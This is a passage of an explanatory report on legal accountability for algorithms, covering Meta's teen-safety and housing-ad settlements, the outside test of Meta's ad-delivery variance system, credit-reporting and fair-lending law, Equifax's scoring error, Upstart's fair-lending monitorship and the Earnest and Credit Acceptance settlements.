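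The auditor will check compliance for five years, according to Fortune (2026), although most of Meta's obligations last ten. The public will get summaries, but the states apparently must keep the full reports confidential, Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to repeat the auditor's calculations. Only the participating governments can enforce the agreement, so a teenager or parent who notices a violation has to persuade a state to act.

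Meta owes the last $5 billion or so of its settlement with state attorneys general only if TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, both adopt similar time limits, night blocks and age checks and each pay about $5.3 billion, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). Meta's daily limit for teenagers would then fall to one hour, and its night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

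This unusual term addresses a real problem. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Suppose a girl spends three hours a day on Instagram, and after the limit takes effect she spends two hours there and one on TikTok. Meta's records will show that her use has fallen by a third, but an auditor who sees only those records can't tell that her total time on social media hasn't changed.

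Rivals might agree to the terms because they fear being sued themselves. If Google expected the states to seek $100 billion, paying $5.3 billion would be cheaper if it thought its chance of losing was more than about 5%, leaving aside legal fees and lost advertising. Meta faced a similar choice. The four states at trial were seeking roughly $200 billion, and Meta's guaranteed payments to all the participating governments come to about 6% of that.

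### Is a settlement worse than a verdict?

Critics of settlements object that companies buy silence. Jackson (2026) observed in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Meta's agreement ended the trial before Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, could testify or the jury could reach a verdict. By its terms, the agreement sets no precedent in states that didn't join, and other plaintiffs generally can't use it as evidence. A verdict against Meta might have shown every company with a similar product that it was breaking the law.

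The objection is strongest for private settlements, which often keep both the terms and the evidence secret. The consent judgment against Meta, including its rules for teenagers, is public. Later plaintiffs can also still cite rulings made before a settlement, such as the judge's refusal in June to throw out the states' claims against Meta before trial, and the early rulings against SafeRent. But none of these rulings is a finding that the product did harm, so the next plaintiff still has to prove that from the beginning.

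By going to trial, New Mexico won a verdict in March 2026 and a court order against Meta in August, but it couldn't get an independent auditor like the one in the multistate deal, according to Swift (2026). A settlement can include terms that a court might not order, and a company that has agreed to them is less likely to spend years appealing.

Critics cited by Calvert point out that some of the agreement's limits on teenagers might violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them. Because Meta consented to the limits, courts may never decide the question. EFF worries that a state could use the agreement to press Meta to hide posts about abortion or sexual health from teenagers, and that Meta has given up the constitutional defenses it would otherwise have had.

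How much evidence stays hidden after a settlement depends partly on who can still sue. Meta's settlement doesn't end the claims of individuals and school districts, whose lawyers can seek the same internal documents and question the same witnesses. When a settlement ends the only case, the evidence may stay sealed permanently. A state could prevent that by refusing to settle until the company agrees to publish the test results and internal studies obtained in discovery.

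## Did Meta's housing-advertising settlement help the people it was meant to protect?

When an advertiser buys space on Facebook or Instagram, Meta's algorithm decides which members of the chosen audience see the ad. From January 2023 to June 2026, a court-enforced settlement set numerical targets to limit how far the algorithm could skew the audience for American housing ads by race or sex. Researchers with no ties to either side later measured what had changed.

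### How the case came about

In 2016 ProPublica revealed that advertisers on Facebook could stop African Americans from seeing their housing ads. Facebook promised to catch discriminatory ads, but a year later reporters could still exclude African Americans, Muslims and people interested in wheelchair ramps. In March 2019 the company settled a suit by civil rights groups. It created a separate portal for housing, job and credit ads, with fewer ways to target people, and said it would limit how its algorithm considered race and sex there.

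The portal restricted how advertisers could target ads, but Meta's algorithm still chose which of the targeted people saw them. *Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) found that ads with neutral targeting could still reach skewed audiences. ProPublica and researchers from Northeastern University and Upturn, a nonprofit, found the same problem in the new portal. The way Facebook interpreted the picture and text of an ad for a janitor's job affected how many women saw it. Meta later acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which groups saw an ad even when advertisers couldn't target by sex, age or zip code.

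HUD charged Facebook with housing discrimination in 2019, and in June 2022 the Justice Department sued and settled on the same day. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It also agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool called Special Ad Audience, which found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system that would reduce the skew in ad delivery.

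The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size, but the settlement would have become void at the end of 2022 if the two sides had not agreed on numerical targets by December. The government could then have gone back to court. The two sides did agree on targets, which extended the settlement to June 27, 2026.

### What the settlement measures

Meta calls its program the Variance Reduction System. For each ad, the system compares the groups eligible to see it with the groups that received its impressions. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. The delivery variance is

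V = ½ × Σ |e − d|

where e is a group's share of the eligible audience, d is its share of the ad's impressions, and Σ adds up the differences for all the groups. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|), or 0.1. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 10% of the impressions from women to men.

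The eligible shares give more weight to people who saw more ads of any kind in the previous 30 days. If 100 eligible men each saw 100 ads and 100 eligible women each saw 200, the men's eligible share is one-third, although they are half the people. This weighting has a practical reason, because Meta can't show many ads to someone who rarely opens the app. But Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that a fairness target should not depend on whom the platform showed ads to in the past.

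Meta calculates variance for sex and race separately, which can hide a skew that involves both. If the eligible audience contains equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, an ad shown only to Black women and White men, in equal numbers, has zero variance on both measures. Meta's *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022) listed age among the demographics the company would focus on, but the settlement's targets cover only sex and race.

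The targets require only a certain share of housing ads to have a low variance, and that share is slightly lower for ads with at least 300 impressions than for those with 1,000 or more. The table gives the targets for ads with 1,000 or more impressions and the results from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

| Delivery variance | Share of ads required | Share of ads, May–August 2024 |
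|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. These figures can't show how much difference the system made, because they don't include what the shares would have been without it.

### How the system changes who sees an ad

Each time Meta has space to fill on someone's screen, it runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. It gives each ad a total value:

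total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's estimate of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta bids for them. The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid by a number that makes the ad more or less likely to win the auction.

Suppose an apartment ad bids $10 for a click and has a quality score worth $0.05. Meta estimates that Ana has a 2% chance of clicking and Beth a 1% chance, so the ad's total value is $0.25 for Ana and $0.15 for Beth. If the best rival ad is worth $0.20 for each of them, Ana sees the apartment and Beth doesn't. Multiplying the bid for Beth by 1.6 raises her total to $0.21, and she sees it too. Multiplying the bid for Ana by 0.7 instead cuts her total to $0.19, and neither woman sees it. Either change narrows the gap between them,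 but only the first shows the apartment to anyone new.

The part of the system that picks the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the person and the latest measurement of the ad's variance, but not anyone's race or sex. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance. To measure variance by race, Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes. That method mislabeled many people when researchers tested it on North Carolina voters, so an ad's true variance may be larger than Meta calculates.

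### An outside test

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) published the first independent test of the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran two copies of each ad, labeling one as a housing ad to turn the system on and leaving the other unlabeled to keep it off. Because Meta may reject unlabeled housing ads, they used ads for a hair product, golf, two colleges, insurance and a financial product.

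Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. Its audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The two copies went to separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. The researchers tested each of the six ads for race and for sex, using three pairs of audiences for each test, which made 36 pairs of ads.

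The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 race tests without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the system, so there was less to correct.

Imana and colleagues had to estimate the eligible shares, which Meta doesn't reveal to advertisers. They used the average share of delivery to Black users across all the ads run with the system on, which was 42%. This is partly circular, because ads tend to be close to their own average even when that average is wrong. But a separate check supports the estimate. Meta had matched more of the White voters on the uploaded lists to accounts than of the Black voters, and the matched audiences were about 43% Black.

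The housing label may also trigger other changes in how Meta handles an ad, and the test can't separate their effects from those of the bid adjustments. This hardly matters to someone looking for a home, because real housing ads carry the same label. The settlement almost certainly changed the algorithm's results on the measure the government chose.

### Fewer people for the same money

With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. These are largely the same finding, because reaching 9.8% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. Advertisers pay the extra cost, and Meta doesn't tell them how the system has changed their bids.

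Whether a disadvantaged group gains depends on how much its share of the people an ad reaches rises compared with how much the total reached falls. For example, an apartment ad might have an eligible audience that is half Black and half White. Without the system, the ad reaches 1,000 people, 400 of them Black. With the system, it reaches 902.

| | Black people reached | White people reached |
|---|---|---|
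| Without the system | 400 | 600 |
| With it, if the Black share rises to 48% | 433 | 469 |
| With it, if the Black share rises to 43% | 388 | 514 |

In the last row, fewer people in both groups see the ad, although its audience is more balanced. The number of Black people who see it increases only if their share of the audience rises above about 44%.

This kind of leveling down happened in the study. Imana and colleagues looked closely at the hair-product ad, which Meta had shown mostly to Black users and to women when the system was off. In four of six comparisons, turning the system on reduced the number of people the ad reached in both groups. In another, one group lost a lot and the other had no matching gain. (The researchers later corrected an error in the figures for men, which didn't change their conclusions.)

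The study used a hair-product ad, which is a poor stand-in for an apartment listing, and the groups that had been seeing less of the ad were White users and men. It shows that the system can narrow a gap by showing an ad less to the group that had been seeing it more, but not how often it does this with housing ads. No published study seems to have measured whether the settlement led Black or Hispanic families to see more housing ads, or whether any of them found a home through those ads.

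### What Meta could do and still comply

The targets are based on impressions rather than people. If equal numbers of men and women are eligible to see an ad, an algorithm could show it once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance would be zero. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta may let 19% of the larger housing ads exceed the 10% limit for race, and it can choose which ones. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers examined nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, because Meta publishes spending and impressions for those. The largest 19% of the ads had 79% of all the impressions. Exempting the same number of ads at random would have exempted only about 19% of impressions.

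There is no evidence that Meta exempted its biggest housing ads. In Guidehouse's figures, ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the race target slightly more often than the full group did, with 85.5% of ads within 10% compared with 83.8%. But few of those ads had a million impressions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the biggest ones. The researchers recommend separate targets for large and small ads, which would be easy to add to a future settlement.

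The settlement also allows leveling down, since none of the targets limits how far an ad's total audience may shrink. In the auction example, Meta could comply either by showing the apartment ad to Beth or by hiding it from Ana.

The government might not have foreseen all of this in 2022. Applying such a target to an advertising system was new, and even experts disagreed about what fairness should mean there, as Mashayekhi (2023) and other Meta researchers pointed out. But the agreement explicitly specified impressions, and advertisers had long used reach as a separate measure.

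### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Guidehouse received figures Meta had already added up for each ad, including the eligible and actual impressions for each group and Meta's own calculation of the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the results, and in the fifth report its figures matched Meta's exactly on all eight targets.

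An exact match rules out mistakes in the arithmetic, but not in Meta's counts of impressions. Guidehouse had no direct access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads. Meta also added random noise to the race figures to protect users' privacy, which made those figures harder to verify.

Imana and colleagues are somewhat unfair to describe Guidehouse's review as little more than recomputing a formula. Guidehouse also built an artificial dataset to test Meta's methods for sampling users, adding noise and assigning race. It found that the results depended on how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone a race, but accepted Meta's 50% threshold as standard practice. It also noted that Meta left out some impressions, such as those for users whose sex was unknown, and concluded that there were too few to affect compliance.

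More access to Meta's records would not have led Guidehouse, the reviewer, to expose the fall in reach, because the settlement's targets didn't cover reach or cost. Even with every record, Guidehouse would still have had to certify that Meta complied. The settlement already let it request anything necessary to verify the targets, and if it couldn't resolve a dispute with Meta over a request, the Justice Department and Meta had to ask the court to decide.

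In January 2023 the Justice Department concluded that Meta's system would "substantially reduce the variances" in housing ads, and the outside test supports that prediction. Meta's civil rights chief wrote that the system helped distribute ads more equitably (Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). He was right if equity means a balanced mix of impressions. It could also mean that more people from a neglected group hear about an apartment, and neither Meta's reports nor Guidehouse's can show whether that happened.

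### Job and credit ads

The settlement covered only housing, but Meta extended the system to American job and credit ads in October 2023. It had also chosen to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for those ads, according to *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* (Cormican, 2022). Any advertiser could confirm that the tool was gone, but only a test could show how strongly Meta was adjusting the bids.

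Imana and colleagues tested this by giving the hair-product ad different labels.

| Label on the ad | Share delivered to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

When the eligible share was estimated at 42%, the job and credit versions had a variance well above the 10% limit for housing ads. The voluntary system had made only a small difference.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one ad that the researchers ran three times under each label. The pattern was the same in all three audiences, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but an actual job ad might have produced a different result. The researchers suspect that Meta tolerates more variance on ads where no court requires a limit. The system may also work more slowly on those ads, in which case a test longer than a day might have found a larger effect.

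Meta could show how well its system works for job and credit ads by publishing its targets for them, as the researchers recommend. Until it does, outsiders can learn almost nothing about this from an announcement that the system now covers job ads. Meta has also widened the credit category to include financial products and services since January 2025 (Meta's *Ads and Commerce*), but this helps only if Meta corrects how those ads are delivered.

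In 2022, ProPublica quoted Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against Meta, as saying of algorithmic bias that "it's a question of will." The difference between ads labeled as housing and ads labeled as jobs fits his view. Meta had a working method for housing ads, so any technical obstacle to using it for job ads was probably small.

### Splitting the budget

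To find out whether the loss of reach was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the combined results with those of one $20 campaign that used Meta's system.

In most of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost per person. This may be because each small campaign could reach the cheapest viewers within its own group, while Meta's system had to outbid rivals for some people and pass over others. The researchers compared budget splitting only with Meta's system, so it may still cost more than running an uncorrected ad.

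They present it as an incomplete solution. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach than others. The number of campaigns also grows quickly as an advertiser adds groups. Four racial groups and two sexes would need eight campaigns, and adding five age bands would raise that to 40.

Ordinary advertisers often don't know their audience's race, and Meta's rules bar housing advertisers from targeting by it. Meta would therefore have to split the budgets itself, using the estimates of race it already uses to measure variance. Splitting budgets by race might also provoke a legal challenge, especially now that the federal government objects when employers make decisions by race to even out results.

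Other remedies would keep Meta's system but change its limits. A future settlement could bar the system from reducing an ad's total impressions, or make Meta share the extra cost with advertisers. Meta could also give users a setting that turns off its predictions of relevance for housing and job ads. Someone looking for an apartment would not then miss a listing because Meta predicted that people like her were unlikely to click.

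### After June 27, 2026

The settlement appears to have expired on June 27, 2026, as there is no public sign that the parties extended it or ended it early. The court's authority over it would have ended at the same time. Since then, Meta seems to have had no duty under the agreement to run the system, meet the targets or pay a reviewer.

Public reporting stopped well before the settlement ended. The latest review on the Justice Department's case page is the fifth, from October 2024, revised that December. The department last updated the page in January 2025. At one review every four months, at least four more should have followed before the settlement ended. Guidehouse may have written them, but the public can't tell from that page whether Meta kept meeting its targets. Meta promised in December 2023 to post the reports on its site as they came out, but as of July 2026 its announcement had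 no later update.

Neither Meta nor the department seems to have announced whether the system still runs. In August 2026, Meta still had a special category for housing ads, which limits how advertisers can target people. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policies, recorded only trivial edits to the category's help page that month. But the 2019 portal had similar limits, and Meta still delivered ads placed through it unevenly, so the category's survival is weak evidence that Meta is still correcting delivery.

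Meta has some reasons to keep the system. It has already paid to build it, advertisers bear much of the cost of using it, and the government's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations expired with the settlement. But a new federal suit looks unlikely while the administration is retreating from disparate impact, and turning the system off would probably let housing advertisers reach more people for the same money. Meta's weaker performance on job and credit ads suggests that it may do less without court oversight.

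Outsiders don't need Meta's permission to check whether the system still works, because the test uses only features available to ordinary advertisers. If an ad labeled as housing now reaches the same mix of people as an unlabeled copy, Meta has probably switched the system off or weakened it. Repeating all 18 race tests would cost $720 in advertising.

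## Have credit and insurance laws made scoring algorithms answer to applicants?

Meta's housing targets lasted three and a half years, while American credit scoring has been subject to disclosure, dispute and anti-discrimination laws since the 1970s. Credit scoring is therefore the longest available test of whether legal rights can make an algorithm accountable to the people it scores.

The two most important federal laws are the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The first governs credit bureaus, which collect records about borrowers and sell reports and scores based on them. It also covers reports sold to landlords and insurers. The second governs how lenders treat applicants.

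### What an applicant can demand

An applicant can ask a credit bureau what is in her file. A 2003 law requires the three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, to give her a free copy every year, and they now offer one every week online. Her right to see the file does not extend to the formula that turns its records into a score.

If a record is wrong, she can dispute it. The credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it can't verify. The bureau usually asks the lender that supplied the record to check it. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that credit bureaus passed on about 85% of disputed items this way, so the company that supplied a disputed record often decides whether it is wrong.

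A lender that refuses an applicant must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days, that gives the specific main reasons or offers to supply them. If the lender used a credit report, the notice must also name the company that sold it, so the applicant knows where to send a dispute.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. An applicant can sue under either law, so in theory a refused borrower has a remedy for almost every obstacle she meets.

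### Where the reasons come from

Older credit models are scorecards, which add up points for each fact about an applicant. To find the reasons for a refusal, a lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with a benchmark and reports the largest shortfalls. Federal guidance allows more than one benchmark, and the choice of benchmark can change which reasons the lender reports.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
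|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 40 | 65 | 55 |
| Balances compared with credit limits | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 | 30 |

This applicant's largest shortfall is 25 points for late payments when compared with people who barely passed, but 25 points for high balances when compared with all applicants. The lender could lawfully list either reason first in the notice.

Machine-learning models have no such points to subtract, because the effect of one fact can depend on another. Suppose a model gives an applicant with a long history and low balances a 4% chance of default. A short history alone raises this to 6%, high balances alone raise it to 8%, and the two together raise it to 20%. If the lender adds the short history first, the history accounts for 2 percentage points of the increase and the balances for 14. If the lender adds the balances first, they account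 for 4 percentage points and the history for 12.

A common solution, Shapley values, averages each factor's effect over every possible order. The short history then accounts for 7 points and the high balances for 9, which add up to the full increase of 16. The lender would list high balances first and short history second.

These reasons are accurate but leave out what the applicant most needs to know. If the lender refuses anyone above 10%, correcting either problem would be enough to get her approved. She might be able to pay down her balances this month, but building a longer history would take years. The lender doesn't have to tell her in the notice which reason she can act on, how far she is from approval, or even how a factor counted against her. There seems to be little evidence on how often people who act on the reasons are later approved.

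Using a complicated model doesn't exempt lenders from the duty to give specific reasons. In the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), federal agencies pointed to guidance that opaque technology is no defense and that the reasons must be accurate and specific. The statute itself also requires specific reasons, so the duty doesn't depend on that guidance.

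### How often credit files are wrong

A study published by the Federal Trade Commission in 2012 provides the best measurement of credit report accuracy. Researchers helped 1,001 people review their reports from all three national bureaus and dispute any suspected errors that might affect their credit.

| Outcome | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found a possible error that could affect their credit | 26% |
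| Got at least one report changed after a dispute | 21% |
| Had a score change as a result | 13% |
| Moved to a better credit-risk category | 5% |

About four in five people who found and disputed a possible error in their credit files got something changed. But 42 years after Congress passed the law, about one person in 20 still had errors serious enough to make a loan more expensive. If that share held across the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files, about 10 million people would have such errors.

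The participants also had expert help, which most applicants don't. In a follow-up published in 2015, the commission contacted 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 84 still believed some of the information was wrong, and half of that group planned to give up.

Nobody seems to have repeated the original study, so it is unclear whether files have become more accurate. In 2021, 34% of nearly 6,000 Consumer Reports volunteers found at least one error. That figure isn't comparable with the original study's because the participants chose to take part and many of the errors were in personal details such as names and addresses.

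Complaints to the CFPB have surged recently, and about 85% of those it received in 2024 concerned credit or consumer reporting. The surge doesn't settle whether the laws have made scoring algorithms answer to applicants, because complaints can rise without files getting worse.

In 2019, the three national credit bureaus reported giving relief in response to nearly 25% of the complaints covered by a CFPB review. In 2021, they reported giving it for fewer than 2%. They had begun to reject many complaints, saying that third parties had submitted them, so part of the fall may have been justified. But the CFPB (2025) found that Equifax had failed to maintain reasonable procedures for processing disputes and had sometimes not promptly blocked information linked to identity theft.

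People can't always sue for damages over a wrong record. TransUnion had labeled 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could claim damages in federal court. No lender had yet seen the false labels in the others' files.

### The right records and the wrong score

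Checking a credit file can't reveal an error in how a score was calculated. On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed code on the server that ran its scoring models, and it sent some lenders wrong scores until April 8, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*.

An applicant who checked her records during those three weeks might have found nothing to dispute. A lender that refused her could have listed the usual reasons, such as high balances, without knowing that her score was wrong.

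Equifax publicly acknowledged the error that August. According to Insurance Journal's *Equifax Says Consumer Credit Scores Changed in Computer Error* (2022), the company said that most scores had not changed, and that only a small number of the people whose scores did change may have received a different credit decision. It said fewer than 300,000 people had scores that moved by at least 25 points. That is a small share of American borrowers, but 25 points can be enough to change an interest rate.

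| Date | Case | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | New York attorney general | $725,000 |
| January 2025 | CFPB, which also covered dispute handling | $15 million |
| August 2026 | Class action by consumers | $100 million |

The plaintiffs' lawyers call Equifax's $100 million settlement by far the largest in a class action under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). The plaintiffs argued that Equifax had not followed reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", as the act requires. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that a federal judge gave preliminary approval on August 17. Equifax denies wrongdoing, and the court will hold a final hearing on January 22, 2027, according to Kiplinger.

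Roughly 4 million people could be covered, so the fund comes to about $25 each before legal fees. Claimants could receive the estimated amount of about $95 to $280 only if most of the people covered don't file a claim.

Equifax corrected the code before the public knew about the problem, so the lawsuits did not fix the scores, but they may make another error less likely. In New York, Equifax agreed to update its policies for changing code and to improve staff training, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025).

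The larger incentive is financial. The act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for willful violations. With 4 million people in the class, a court that found the violation willful could have awarded at least $400 million, even if few members had lost a loan.

### Two models, nearly as good

An applicant can dispute an error in her record, but that process doesn't let her challenge a model for rejecting too many people like her. For that, she or a regulator could argue under disparate-impact law that the lender should have used a less discriminatory alternative.

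Such alternatives often exist because many models can predict repayment about equally well. A lender can look for them by training hundreds of versions of its model with different variables and settings, then recording each version's accuracy and approval gap.

Suppose a lender has 5,000 applicants from each of two groups and enough money for 6,000 loans.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 3,400 (68%) | 3,150 (63%) |
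| Group B approved | 2,600 (52%) | 2,850 (57%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Loans that default | 300 (5.00%) | 315 (5.25%) |

Model 2 approves 250 more people from group B than Model 1 does, but 15 more borrowers default. Because the number of loans is fixed, Model 2 also refuses 250 people from group A whom Model 1 would have approved. A lender with more money could avoid those refusals by making more loans.

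Whether Model 2 is good enough depends on how the lender judges those 15 defaults. By chance alone, the number of defaults under Model 1 would typically vary by about 17 from one batch of loans to the next (√(6,000 × 0.05 × 0.95)), so a lender that switched models might never notice the difference.

But the models agree about most applicants, so the lender can also compare them directly on the rest. Suppose they disagree only about 250 people from group A, whom only Model 1 approves, and 250 from group B, whom only Model 2 approves. If 20 people from group A and 35 from group B default, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Model 2 is probably a little worse, but the difference is too small to stand out in the lender's overall results.

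### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart, which runs an online lending platform, and the law firm that monitored it disagreed about almost exactly this question. Upstart's model uses machine learning and unusual data, including where borrowers went to college. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed the findings, and several senators wrote to the company. That December, Upstart agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, test its model and publish the results.

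No court ordered the monitorship, but the monitor had far more access than an outside auditor usually gets. It looked for variables that worked as stand-ins for race, national origin, sex or age, and found no evidence of any. It couldn't rule out that the model created stand-ins internally by combining variables.

The monitor found a gap in approvals, with Black applicants' impact ratio below 0.90, the threshold it used in place of the looser 0.80. The gap alone didn't show that Upstart had broken the law, because the monitor had not adjusted for applicants' creditworthiness, but it prompted a search for alternative models. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) describes two in detail, which it calls Model 2 and Model 4.

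| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on Upstart's own scale | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Lending partners' expected profit | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Black applicants' impact ratio | Higher | At least 0.90 |

The monitor set a limit of 10 points, based on how much the existing model's performance was likely to vary. Model 2 was within that limit and predicted defaults about as well as the existing model. The monitor would probably have recommended it, but Upstart updated its model before the tests were finished, so neither alternative went into use.

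Another test suggested that small differences in accuracy might not last. An alternative model did 8.9 points worse than a simplified baseline on loans from the period used to build the models, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor treated this result cautiously, partly because it had used later data to choose which variables to remove.

Upstart objected to the limit itself. It wanted to compare the two models' accuracy directly, as in the 250-person comparison above, and argued that its business depended on giving lenders and investors the most accurate predictions possible. The estimated 3.6% fall in partners' profit supports this argument somewhat, since an investor might well care about a loss that large. But the estimate assumed that the existing model's predictions were correct, and the monitor had found that the model overpredicted defaults.

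The monitor's reply is stronger on policy grounds. Developers train a lender's existing model to do as well as possible on the lender's chosen measure, so an alternative will usually do slightly worse on it. If an alternative must match the existing model's performance exactly, a lender can search diligently and still almost never have to change its model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) warned that such testing "risks simply becoming window-dressing". The monitor also acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

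The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point, though Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It improved the testing it did before each model update, adopted the 0.90 threshold and expanded its search for alternatives. Citing the cost, it planned to use its newest search technique to close approval gaps only when the ratio of approval rates fell below 0.80. Before the testing began, it had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-test scores and had adjusted how it treated colleges where one racial group made up at least 80% of students.

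Upstart changed how it builds its model, but the monitor's reports don't show that the approval gap for Black applicants narrowed as a result. Upstart said its approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor had not verified that claim.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

In July 2025 another lender, the student loan company Earnest, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a legal settlement over its underwriting, including its use of college data. Since 2014 Earnest had used a three-stage algorithmic process with "knockout rules" that automatically rejected some applicants, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025).

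One of Earnest's models used the average default rate of borrowers from an applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Two graduates with the same income and debts could get different offers because borrowers from their colleges had repaid at different rates, which neither graduate could change. The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions and had automatically rejected some people because of their immigration status.

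Earnest had also sent inaccurate adverse-action notices, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). An applicant who received one could have spent months correcting something that had not caused the refusal. She would also have had little reason to suspect that the notice was inaccurate, since only someone with the lender's records could compare it with what the model did. The attorney general could demand those records, as could most of the successful challengers in the survey of 168 cases.

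Earnest agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, to adopt written policies on AI and to report regularly to the state. The state can check that Earnest has removed a variable, but this may not close the gap if other variables, such as degree subject or zip code, carry much of the same information. Neither Earnest nor the state has published approval rates from before and after the change.

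### A model that predicted failure

The scoring model in the Credit Acceptance case may have been quite accurate. The company finances cars for people with poor credit, and it scores each loan by the share of payments it expects to collect. State attorneys general alleged that it made loans that it knew or should have known borrowers couldn't afford, including some on which it predicted it wouldn't recover even the principal.

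A lender can profit from such a loan because it pays the dealer less than the borrower owes. Suppose a borrower owes $18,000 and the model predicts that the lender will collect 65%, or $11,700. If the lender pays the dealer $9,000, it expects to make $2,700 before expenses, even if the borrower loses the car. Credit Acceptance says it uses these forecasts to set its payments to dealers, with the aim of maximizing economic profit.

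Accounts of the complaint that the CFPB and New York filed against Credit Acceptance in 2023 differ on how often the company expected loans to fail. amNewYork reported that its algorithm projected that 25% of New York loans would not be fully repaid, while PYMNTS's *CFPB and NY Attorney General Sue Auto Lender Credit Acceptance* put the figure at 40% of borrowers. The CFPB withdrew from the case in April 2025.

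A separate coalition of states settled with the company in September 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement With Subprime Auto Lender* (2026) reports $60 million in cash and $634 million in canceled debt for borrowers. Claims Journal's *Credit Acceptance Reaches $710M Predatory Auto Lending Settlement With Most States* (2026) gives a larger total, apparently because it includes about $15 million for the states.

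The settlement changes what happens to people with low scores, though it doesn't appear to require a new score. For five years, if certain risky loans fail quickly, Credit Acceptance must cancel 95% of the debt and may not sue to collect the rest. That gives the company a reason to act on its own prediction before it makes the loan. For seven years, it must also cap car prices for some customers at 109% of retail book value. New warnings about the risk of default may help less, since the repayment notice on credit card statements had so little effect.

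The agreement took effect on November 2, 2026, so it is too early to measure its results. As with the health algorithm, an audit of the model's accuracy might have found nothing wrong.

### Disparate impact in lending now

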